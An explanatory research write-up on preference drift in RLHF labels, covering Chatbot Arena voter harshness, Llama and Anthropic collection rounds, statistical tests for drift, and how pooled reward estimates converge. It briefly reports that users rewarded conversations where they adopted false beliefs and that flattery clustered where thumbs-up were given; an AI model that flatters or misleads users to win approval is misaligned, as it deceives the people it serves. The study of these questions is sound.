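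The evidence is only suggestive. Trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and that result would not pass a standard correction for testing five qualities. Homework made up 69% of the conversations. A matching email doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, and asking people to reconsider a rating may encourage them to change it.

Consequences can change a rating only if people notice them. In the Claude feedback, *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations got fewer thumbs up than average when users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's advice in ways they regretted, but more than average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

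Outside events can change which answer is best without changing anyone's values. A new policy at work, for instance, can make a previously correct answer wrong. The effect of changing social norms is harder to isolate. If people became more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, that would affect both the conversations they bring and how they judge the replies. Chatbot Arena votes suggest that standards may also rise as people get used to better models, and earlier assistants may have shaped what people now want.

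### Which changes should a developer follow?

The cause of a change determines what a developer should do about it. If labellers waver at random, the developer only needs to collect more labels. If they take shortcuts because they are tired, those shortcuts can all bias the labels in the same direction, so the developer should filter them out or correct for them. If people change their minds because they have learned something or thought more carefully, the developer should follow the later judgment. A considered change is one that a person has reasons for and would stand by, but a record of choices doesn't include those reasons.

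Keswani and colleagues illustrate the problem with participants who came to rely on fewer features. These participants may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Suppose one participant tires, another decides that only life-years matter, and both end up choosing by life-years alone. If their choice probabilities match in every session, no method that uses only their choices can tell them apart, however many choices it has. In the earlier example of detailed and brief answers, assuming the wrong explanation would give the reward difference the wrong sign.

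Each common remedy for changing preferences assumes a particular cause. Son and colleagues give older labels less weight, which makes sense if people changed their minds after thinking. If people were getting tired, it would give the most weight to their worst labels. Filtering out unstable judgments assumes that the instability is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 of 821 judgments that rated one answer "much better", because people repeated their weaker preferences less reliably.

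Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the result as well as its precision. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The filter changed whose labels enter the average above, but it is unclear whether it improved the labels. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary.

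Keswani and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to choices a developer has already collected. A planned experiment could help distinguish tiredness from a change of mind by having people rest and then judge the same pairs again. Only those who had been tired should return to their earlier pattern. The kidney study partly did this, since its sessions took about 22 minutes and were two days apart. Ordinary tiredness is therefore a poor explanation for a trend across sessions, although growing boredom with the task could still produce one. The study asked members of the public about hypothetical patients over a period of days, so it can't show how a transplant doctor's judgment might change over years.

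Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but their participants' explanations didn't always match their behaviour. Those with the most stable answers tended to name more features as important than their choices reflected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a more serious problem. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't report the switch in 91% of these cases, and many praised the answer they had rejected.

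A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person thought about a preference, or even had it, though people's explanations of their real choices may still be true. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a face they hadn't chosen as their own choice carried that false preference into later choices.

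## Do labels drift between rounds of data collection?

Developers who use RLHF usually collect preference data in rounds, training a model on the data from one round and using it to collect more in the next. The labels can differ considerably between rounds, but so much else changes that this is weak evidence of a change in preferences.

### What happens in a round

Each round repeats the three steps of RLHF. People compare answers from the newest models, often two different models for each prompt, and sometimes rate how much better the chosen answer is. Developers usually add the new comparisons to the old ones before fitting the reward model. They then train new policies and use the best ones to generate answers for the next round.

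Developers collect preference data in repeated rounds because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Training pushes the policy towards answers with unusually high scores, and the reward model has seen the fewest comparisons of such answers.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes repeated rounds of data collection. In every round, the developer draws prompts from the same distribution, samples two answers from the current policies, and gets a choice between them from the same underlying Bradley-Terry model, so only the answers change. In real projects, the prompts, people, instructions and tools change too.

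The tools annotators use can also affect their labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an open reward-model project, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. Their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes about the task, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other language models. These gains measure how useful the labels were, not how many choices changed. But a developer who gave its annotators a search engine between rounds should expect some labels to change for that reason alone.

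### Collection at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's early assistant is one of the first well-documented cases. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes helpfulness data collected in three stages. The first 44,000 comparisons came from a model that had not been through RLHF. Another 52,000 came from a system that wrote several answers, usually 16, and showed people the one a reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from RLHF models that the researchers updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

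The researchers tested whether the later stages helped by training two policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset came only from the first stage, and the other drew evenly from all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three stages. But the final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of test comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Changing preferences could cause such a decline, though the researchers attributed it to better answers being harder to tell apart.

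The researchers also reported that the crowd had changed during the project and had probably improved. In one test, the gaps between some models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. They suggested three reasons: a different way of sampling answers, a different crowd, or "changes in crowdworker expectations", since the workers had by then mostly been talking to better models. The last would be induced preference change, but they could not separate its effect from those of the other two using this test.

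Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last 249,356, as Meta added annotators and they got faster with practice. Meta asked the annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The average answer grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 259. Meta also kept about 1.5 million older public comparisons in the training mix throughout, so its reward models also learned from people who had worked under quite different instructions.

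For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and made the prompts more complex as the model improved. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each round's reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches, whose answers were closest to what the current policy would write. If preferences had changed between rounds, the reward model would have averaged the old and new ones, while DPO would have mostly followed the new ones. Meta also used the reward model to pick example answers for another stage of training, so that stage and DPO could have trained the policy toward different preferences.

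Public records of more recent data collection are incomplete. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that OpenAI had described its preference data for InstructGPT in some detail but published almost nothing about the data for GPT-4. Much of the open research on repeated rounds can't show whether human labels drift, because it uses a fixed scoring model in place of people, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) do.

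### When the answers become more alike

Llama 2's annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Over the 14 batches, the share of ratings at the bottom of this scale rose sharply and the share at the top fell. Meta attributed this to its models improving, so that annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. A developer looking at the same ratings might instead conclude that the annotators had become indifferent or careless.

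In the Bradley-Terry model, labels can drift even when people's preferences stay fixed. Suppose that an early pair of answers has rewards of 1.5 and 0.11. The difference is 1.39, so 80% of people choose the better answer. A later pair has rewards of 3.0 and 2.8. The difference is only 0.2, so 55% choose the better answer. Each answer would get the same reward in either period, but strong preferences have become rarer because the later answers are closer in reward.

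A reward model can seem to go out of date when newer batches contain a larger share of close comparisons. Meta's helpfulness model for Llama 2 agreed with annotators in 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons rated "significantly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better". Its accuracy would be 67.7% on a batch split evenly between these two kinds and 61.2% on a batch in which three quarters were "negligibly better", even if neither the model nor the annotators had changed.

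More similar answers are enough to explain the trend toward weaker preferences in Llama 2's ratings, though the ratings don't prove that raters' tastes stayed the same. Developers tend to discard weak preferences before training. Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest available rating, and for Llama 3 Meta dropped the lower two of four levels. With this filtering, a trend like Llama 2's would mainly reduce the number of usable comparisons.

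To detect a change in preferences, a developer has to keep the answers the same between rounds. OpenAI did this in its 2020 work on summaries by repeating a check comparison, but ordinary rounds use new answers each time.

### Do later labels contradict earlier ones?

If preferences reversed between rounds, one reward model should struggle to fit all the rounds at once. A detailed recent account from Meta allows a rough test. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a series of reward models, each on all the data up to a given batch, and tested them on four batches from late 2024. These are the results for annotators who judged answers in finished conversations:

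| Reward model's data end in | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did only somewhat better than guessing on batches it had not learned from. But the December model, which learned from all four batches, did slightly better on the September comparisons than the September model had. It should have done worse if the later labels had contradicted the earlier ones, so the top row alone doesn't show that annotators changed their minds in October.

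Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. The pattern looks more like covariate shift than label drift, with each batch containing questions that earlier ones hadn't covered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a network with 70 billion parameters could fit contradictory batches by using cues such as topic or style to identify which batch a conversation came from.

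The guidelines changed in one respect. The model's use of emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12, so Meta adjusted the guidelines and the mix of data for the next three versions. An earlier model can therefore influence later labels through the developer's instructions, even if the annotators' tastes stay the same.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The Chatbot Arena votes come closer to a repeated comparison, because the models in each pair stayed the same. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes on 2,231 such pairs, cast over about sixteen months. Voters wrote their own prompts and could choose either answer, call a tie, or say both were bad.

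The researchers compared each pair of models with itself over time:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only the change in verdicts on the same pair. β is the rise of 1.71 percentage points a month mentioned earlier, with a standard error of 0.18. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ties stayed level, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes that would have picked a winner.

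When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. This share stayed flat from January to August 2024, with a margin of error on the trend of 1.9 points either way, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023 and leveled off only around December, 4 to 6 points below where it started. The early figures are weak evidence of a real change because they rest on few votes and a small set of models. Still, the evidence for stable relative judgments covers only about nine of the sixteen months.

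Rising standards can hide large improvements in models. The researchers estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, where 50% means evenly matched. Yet voters rated both answers as bad in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to test other explanations:

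| Explanation tested | Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjusting for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts without follow-up turns | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only trends between one page update and the next | 1.03 |
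| A changing crowd | Each voter compared with themselves | 1.90 |
| A changing crowd | Each voter compared with themselves on the same pair | 2.30 |

The rise was slightly larger when each voter was compared with themselves, so changes in who was voting can't fully explain it. Among newcomers, the chance that a first vote was "both are bad" also rose by 1.25 percentage points a month. Later newcomers may have already used better models elsewhere, or a different sort of person may have been joining.

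The data on individual voters have limits. The site identified people by network address, so one "voter" could be a household or an office. The researchers could follow only 6% of the addresses for at least a month, though these accounted for 29% of the votes.

Harder prompts are more difficult to rule out as an explanation for the rise. The prompts changed while the models stayed the same, and the records contain no prompt text. Someone who moved from easy essay questions to slightly harder ones with the same difficulty tag would look pickier. By the study's calculation, unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise, but this assumes that prompts can explain very little of how people vote. Under the most generous assumption tested, the figure drops to 2.7. Among prompts that many people submitted, the rise was similar,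 at 1.61 points a month, but not statistically significant.

The study doesn't establish why people became harsher. They may have raised their standards or begun to notice more flaws. Better models are a plausible cause, but the average strength of models on the site tracked the date almost exactly, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, so any effect of better models would have to build up slowly.

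### Choices, ratings and thumbs-up signals

A general rise in standards can change thumbs-up ratings without changing which of two answers people choose. Suppose that answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 0.61, so that 80% of people choose A over B, and that the chance of a thumbs-up is sigmoid(reward − standard). B is rated in the first round, when the standard is 0, and gets a thumbs-up from 65% of people. A is rated in the second round, when the standard has risen to 1.5, and gets a thumbs-up from 62%. A developer who pools the two rounds would conclude that B is the better answer, although 80% of people would still choose A.

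Ratings and thumbs-up signals therefore need a date and something to compare them with. Chen and colleagues showed that unchanged models can provide the comparison. For 18 frequently judged models, they used votes on other pairs to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, then subtracted that estimate. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers may not always want this correction, because if people now need better answers, a current rating should reflect that.

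Thumbs-up rates can also change for reasons unrelated to users' standards. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer. Users also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model's approval rate can change when people start using it for different things. Meta ended up using these signals only to help select training examples, and relied on annotators' comparisons for its main reward.

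Pairwise choices are less vulnerable to drift because an equal change in both rewards cancels out. Drift can still affect them if people can reject both answers and the developer discards those votes. As standards rise, the remaining comparisons will come increasingly from prompts that models already handle well. Chen and colleagues recommend asking people to choose an answer every time and to say separately whether it is acceptable.

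Pairwise choices also offer no protection when a change affects one answer more than the other, as when people tire of long answers.

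## How can changing preferences be detected in a dataset?

The most direct ways to detect a change in preferences require planning before data collection starts, because ordinary data collection rarely repeats a comparison. Other methods work on existing data if each choice has a date, but they rely on more assumptions.

### Repeating the same comparisons

A developer can include the same comparisons in every batch without telling annotators which ones are repeated. If the annotator pool and instructions stay the same but the share choosing answer A changes by more than chance would explain, the change is label drift.

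Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a version of this check while training OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in labellers' criteria as new people join and others gain practice. Most batches included comparisons between reference summaries by the posts' authors and summaries from a baseline model trained only to imitate human summaries. The share of labellers preferring one to the other stayed roughly constant, within noise.

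This is evidence against a large change in how labellers weighed the two kinds of summary, but a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. The team replaced the baseline model several times, and the check has to start again after each replacement. Their training data contain 12,779 comparisons of reference summaries with the second baseline but only 438 with the third. If those 438 were split evenly between two batches, the check would reliably detect only a change of about 13 percentage points or more. The team also gave labellers regular feedback and dismissed the weakest, so the result doesn't show that labellers would stay consistent without supervision.

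The check used summaries from the same sources, but not the same texts. Repeating the exact prompts and answers is stricter, as Chen and colleagues point out. Even then, new annotators can change the share without anyone's judgment changing, so the developer should also check whether the annotators who worked on both batches judged them differently.

Agreement between annotators is a poor substitute for a repeated check because it also depends on how hard the comparisons are. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest. If a developer moved from the easiest pairs to the hardest, agreement could fall by 15 points even if everyone's criteria stayed the same.

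### How many comparisons a check needs

For two batches of equal size, the number of comparisons needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing answer A in the two batches. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 60% to 55%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 comparisons per batch.

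| Change in the share choosing A | Comparisons needed per batch |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 95 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% to 58% | 9,490 |

With 100 check comparisons per batch, a developer would miss a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of people choosing A almost nine times in ten. Evenly matched pairs make the best checks, because detecting a given small change in reward difference takes about five times as many comparisons when 95% of people already choose A as when 50% do.

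The formula also assumes that labels are independent. On Chatbot Arena, the standard error of Chen and colleagues' main trend was 0.07 points a month when they allowed only for similarities between votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18 when they also allowed for events that affected all of a week's votes. In a more extreme hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their labels provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

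With many check pairs, the share of choices for one answer may rise in some pairs and fall in others, leaving the average unchanged. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test of whether every pair has the same choice probability in two sets of data. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it needs at least two comparisons of each pair in each set. With only one, a switch from A to B could be a change of preference or a random choice between equally good answers, and adding more pairs compared only once in each set would not distinguish the two without further assumptions.

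The test found no significant change between two seasons in the relative performance of teams in four European football leagues. It found a difference, however, between choices people made directly and choices inferred from their numerical ratings. A developer who collected ratings in one round and direct comparisons in the next could therefore mistake the effect of the new format for a change in preferences.

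### Asking the same people again

If the same annotators judge the same pairs twice, a change in the annotator pool can't explain differences between the two rounds. Developers can then check the direction of the switches for signs that preferences changed. If annotators have fixed preferences and are merely inconsistent, about as many should switch from A to B as from B to A.

Suppose 500 people compare a detailed and a brief answer twice, and 90 switch to the brief answer while 60 switch to the detailed one. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, gives (90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 6. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1.4% of the time. The 70% agreement rate doesn't show this shift because it counts both kinds of switch the same way. For the same reason, the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures consistency but can't show whether preferences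 moved in one direction.

Asking the same people twice also takes fewer labels. If 32% of them change their answer, about 1,000 repeated comparisons, or 2,000 labels, are enough to detect a net fall of five percentage points. With different people in each batch, detecting the same fall takes about 3,060 labels.

People who remember their first answer to a repeated comparison may give it again even though their preference has changed. As they forget, they will agree with their earlier answers less often, which can look like drift when they are only inconsistent. Fitting a separate model to each session, as the kidney-allocation study did, reduces the effect of memory because people don't have to see the same pairs again.

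In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, with between five weeks and ten months between sessions to limit memory effects. Corrected for chance, the expert's agreement across sessions was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their functions. The expert had devised the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it is not a good explanation for the low agreement on functions.

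This result comes from one person interpreting literature, so it is weak evidence about whether preferences drift. But the expert would have looked fairly stable if only the boundaries had been checked, which suggests that developers should repeat the exact kind of judgment they care about. Very stable answers aren't always reassuring either. Three families of language models scored 0.50 to 0.85 on the functions, although their runs were almost simultaneous. An annotator who had started giving the work to a chatbot might therefore look unusually consistent.

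Developers can also look for change within a session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers picked these nine because of their declines, and some declines happen by chance. Still, passing an attention check doesn't guarantee steady work. Preferences have no correct answers, but a developer could place the same check pairs at random points early and late in sessions and compare the answers.

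### Using the dates in existing data

If a dataset has dates but no planned repeats, a developer can add time to the Bradley-Terry model. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) gives each item a score π that can change, so that the chance of preferring item j to item i at time t is π_j(t) / (π_i(t) + π_j(t)). This suits sports teams, which play many matches. Most answers in preference data appear only once, so it is more practical to let the value of a few features change:

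r(x, a, t) = r(x, a) + γ t f(a)

Here f(a) could be the length of the answer, and γ is the rate at which people's taste for length changes. The developer fits the model once with γ fixed at zero and once with γ free, then compares how probable each version makes the data:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with γ free − log-likelihood with γ = 0)

This is a likelihood ratio test. If taste for length hasn't changed, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If one response's share of the choices in a single pair falls from 60% to 55%, LR is 7.8 with 1,530 comparisons in each batch and 0.5 with 100. The threshold is reliable for small models with one extra parameter. With a neural reward model, the developer could freeze the network's scores and estimate γ from labels that were not used to train it.

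The formula above assumes a steady change. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) drops that assumption and gives guarantees that hold even when the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right.

A time term can also reflect other errors in the statistical model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, choices between versions of the same chatbot model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicted. If later batches contained more comparisons of this kind, people's preferences would seem to have become stronger. Tracking each pair of unchanged chatbot models separately over time avoids this problem.

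A developer can also train one reward model on early labels and another on an equal number of late ones, then test both on withheld labels from each period. If the late pairs are simply harder, both models will do badly on them. If preferences have changed, each model should do best on labels from its own period. New topics can produce the same pattern, so the developer should compare the models on topics that appear in both periods.

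Harder pairs push a reward model's accuracy towards 50% but not below it. If a model trained on early comparisons is wrong more than half the time on a recognisable group of later ones, such as long answers against short ones, it is more likely that preferences have reversed than that the pairs got harder. A reward model can also be wrong this often on unfamiliar answers, so repeating a few comparisons would still be useful.

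Change-point tests estimate when a change happened. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, assume that Bradley-Terry scores stay constant between sudden changes. Their algorithm searches all the ways of dividing the record into periods for the one that minimises

(total misfit of a separate Bradley-Terry model for each period) + λ × (number of periods)

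The misfit is the negative log-likelihood, and λ is a penalty for each extra period. In the example with 1,530 comparisons per batch, splitting the record between the two batches reduces the misfit by 3.9, half the LR above. The algorithm makes this split only if λ is below 3.9. Because it searches many possible dates, it needs a higher penalty than a test of one date chosen in advance.

Li and colleagues prove that the method finds the right number of changes with high probability if the changes are large enough and far enough apart. When any two items can be compared, doubling the number of items requires roughly four times as many comparisons between changes. The proof also assumes that pairs are drawn at random from the same set throughout. Ordinary RLHF rounds break this assumption by introducing new answers, so the method is better suited to a fixed set of comparisons used to check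 for changes.

### Auditing raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. To look for this cause of drift, they propose that an auditor use timestamps to reconstruct sessions and breaks, estimate how much distressing material each rater had recently seen, and look for sudden shifts around changes to guidelines, models or vendors.

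If annotators' choices shift with time on task or exposure to distressing material, even after the auditor accounts for topic, model version and guidelines, this supports the hypothesis that strain affects their labels. Finding no such shift counts against it. If strain affected 20% of labels and raised the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points in those labels, the overall share of validating choices would rise by only 3 points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% takes about 4,350 comparisons per batch.

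So far this is a plan without results. It includes a pilot, which anyone could run on public models, that would compare the models' answers to 200 prompts at successive stages of training. The comparison could reveal a change in the models' emotional style, but, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, it could not show that raters' working conditions caused the change.

### What public datasets allow

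According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, reworded questions or dates that consistency checks need. A few other datasets come closer:

| Dataset | Useful records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena log, August 2024 | Dates and hashed voter identifiers for 1.8 million votes | No prompt or answer text; identifiers follow network addresses |
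| PRISM | Ratings linked to individuals, including repeats of the same answer | Only 683 pairs of closely matching items rated by the same person |
| PluriHarms | Ratings linked to 100 individuals | No identical prompts, and only seven closely matching pairs |
| Setswana sentiment data | A time for every label from three annotators | Sentiment labels instead of preferences |

The Arena log is well suited to fitting time terms and running change-point tests because it records repeated comparisons between the same models. But it doesn't include the text of the answers, so researchers can't use it to check whether voters changed their verdicts on identical answers.

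### Finding the cause

Even a clear pattern in time can have several explanations. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the Setswana students agreed less about tweets they had labelled further apart in time. Agreement fell from 0.98 when the gap was under a minute to 0.80 when it was up to an hour, and was also 0.80 for gaps between an hour and a day. The students' criteria may have drifted apart, but they are unlikely to have drifted that much within an hour and then stopped for the rest of the day.

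The gaps also grew, from under a day on average in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, which overlapped with end-of-term work. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would remove some of this confounding, and randomly choosing when each student labels each tweet would remove more.

Preference data have the same problem when a developer releases a new assistant and changes its guidelines in the same month. To find out whether the assistant changed people's preferences, the developer can ask people who used it and people who didn't to judge the same fixed pairs before and after its release:

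effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

If the share of people choosing detailed answers falls from 60% to 50% among those who use an assistant and from 60% to 56% among those who don't, the estimated effect of the assistant is a fall of 6 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. People who choose to use an assistant may differ in ways that break this assumption, for example by doing more of their reading on phones.

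Random assignment removes that problem. A developer could randomly give half of its new users an assistant that writes long answers and the other half one that writes short answers, then ask everyone to judge the same stored pairs a month later. With one judgment per person, detecting a difference between 60% and 55% would take about 1,530 people in each group. The before-and-after comparison would need about 3,040 people in each of its four samples to detect an effect of that size, if nobody appeared in more than one sample.

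Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which people use stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks before judging the same saved answers. They would follow up later to see how long any effect lasts. Chatbot Arena already provides a limited version of this experiment because the site chooses which models each voter sees. But finding that voters are no harsher after one encounter with a strong model is little evidence about the effect of months of daily use.

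People in such an experiment would still use other assistants and read text written with them, so the result would show how much difference one assistant makes to people already exposed to many.

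## What does a fixed reward estimate converge to when preferences change?

A developer who never checks for drift, or who has too few repeated comparisons to find it, will usually fit one reward to all the labels. With enough labels, the estimate still converges, but to a mix of what people wanted at different dates, in proportions that depend on when the developer collected the labels. The calculations below cover only preference drift, not changes caused by the model, because a model that changes people's preferences also changes its own future training data.

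### The closest wrong model

Fitting a reward model is a case of maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. If some setting of the parameters describes the real process, the estimate approaches it as data accumulate. If none does, the estimate approaches the setting that comes closest, as measured by KL divergence:

KL(g, f) = E_g[log g(X) − log f(X)]

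Here g is the true distribution of the data X, f is the model's distribution, and the average runs over data drawn from g. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood of a model with parameters θ becomes

E_g[log f(X | θ)] = E_g[log g(X)] − KL(g, f_θ)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so the θ that maximises the likelihood also minimises the divergence. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this short derivation. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica 50(1), 1982) states the exact conditions.

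The derivation assumes independent draws from one distribution, but labels from different dates come from different distributions. White's later monograph also covers dependent and heterogeneous data. In a review of it, Cosma Shalizi explains that the theory requires estimates to converge only to the best approximation, not to the truth.

For a single pair of answers, the best approximation is easy to find. Let s be the share of all labels, from every date, that favour answer A, and let d be the fitted reward difference. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

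loss(d) = −s log sigmoid(d) − (1 − s) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

Its slope is sigmoid(d) − s, so the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the recorded one:

d = ln(s / (1 − s))

This is a simple case of White's result. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the recorded labels and the model's predictions.

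With only two answers, a fixed reward can exactly match the share of labels, pooled across dates, that prefer each answer. The error appears only when someone splits the labels by date.

### The detailed and brief answers again

In the earlier example, 80% of people chose the detailed answer in the first period and 30% in the second. If a fraction w of the labels come from the first period, the pooled share is 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w), which gives these estimates:

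| Labels from the first period | Pooled share choosing detail | Estimated reward difference | Average of the true differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 |

The current difference is −0.85 in every row. If more than 40% of the labels come from the first period, the estimate has the wrong sign. Two developers could therefore ask the same population the same question and reach opposite conclusions if one bought most of its labels early and the other bought most of them late.

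Pooling averages the choice probabilities and then converts that average into a reward difference. Because this conversion isn't linear, the estimate also differs from the average of the true reward differences, although the two are close here.

Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. With 10,000 labels, 60% of them from the first period, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.45. The usual formula for this interval assumes the model is correct. The sandwich estimator corrects the formula for misspecified models, but it measures uncertainty about the closest model, which here is still the pooled one.

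Training the policy can turn a modest error in the reward estimate into an extreme error in behavior. Suppose again that these are the only two answers, that the reference model gives them equally often, and that β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 0.1. A policy trained on the estimate of 0.41 gives the detailed answer about 98% of the time. A policy trained on the current difference of −0.85 would give it about once in 4,800 answers. An estimate of −0.41 has the right sign but only about half the right size, and the resulting policy gives the detailed answer less than 2% of the time, so in practice the sign of the estimate matters more than its size.

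DPO has the same problem, because with these two answers its implicit reward difference also converges to ln(s / (1 − s)).

Real datasets rarely contain the same pair in both periods, but old and new labels can still affect the same estimate because a reward model generalises across similar pairs. If the model has learned to recognise detailed answers, an old label about sleep advice and a new one about tax forms can push its estimate of the value of detail in opposite directions.

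### When there are more than two answers

With three or more answers, a fixed reward usually can't match every pooled share, so the fit is a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what that compromise is when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeller's identity and, when preferences depend on the day of the week or the month, the date.

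If labels are unlimited and every pair of answers gets equal weight, the fitted reward provably ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over the other answers, with all the hidden contexts pooled.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) contains a compact version of the proof. At the best fit, every answer i satisfies

Σ_j P(i over j) = Σ_j sigmoid(r_i − r_j)

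where j runs over the other answers. The left side is the answer's total of pooled choice probabilities, and the right side is the total that the model predicts. An answer with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual one. The fit preserves each answer's total but not the result of each pair.

As a result, a third answer can reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose that 45% of labels come from the first period. If people compare only the detailed and brief answers, 52.5% of labels favour the detailed one, and the estimated reward difference is 0.10. Now suppose the third answer is a bulleted list. In the first period, 98% of people chose the brief answer over the list, and more than 99% chose the detailed answer over it. By the second period people had got used to lists, and 60% chose the brief answer over the list, but only 40% chose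 the detailed answer over it.

| Answer | Against detailed | Against brief | Against list | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 52.5% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Brief | 47.5% | – | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| List | 33.4% | 22.6% | – | 28.0% |

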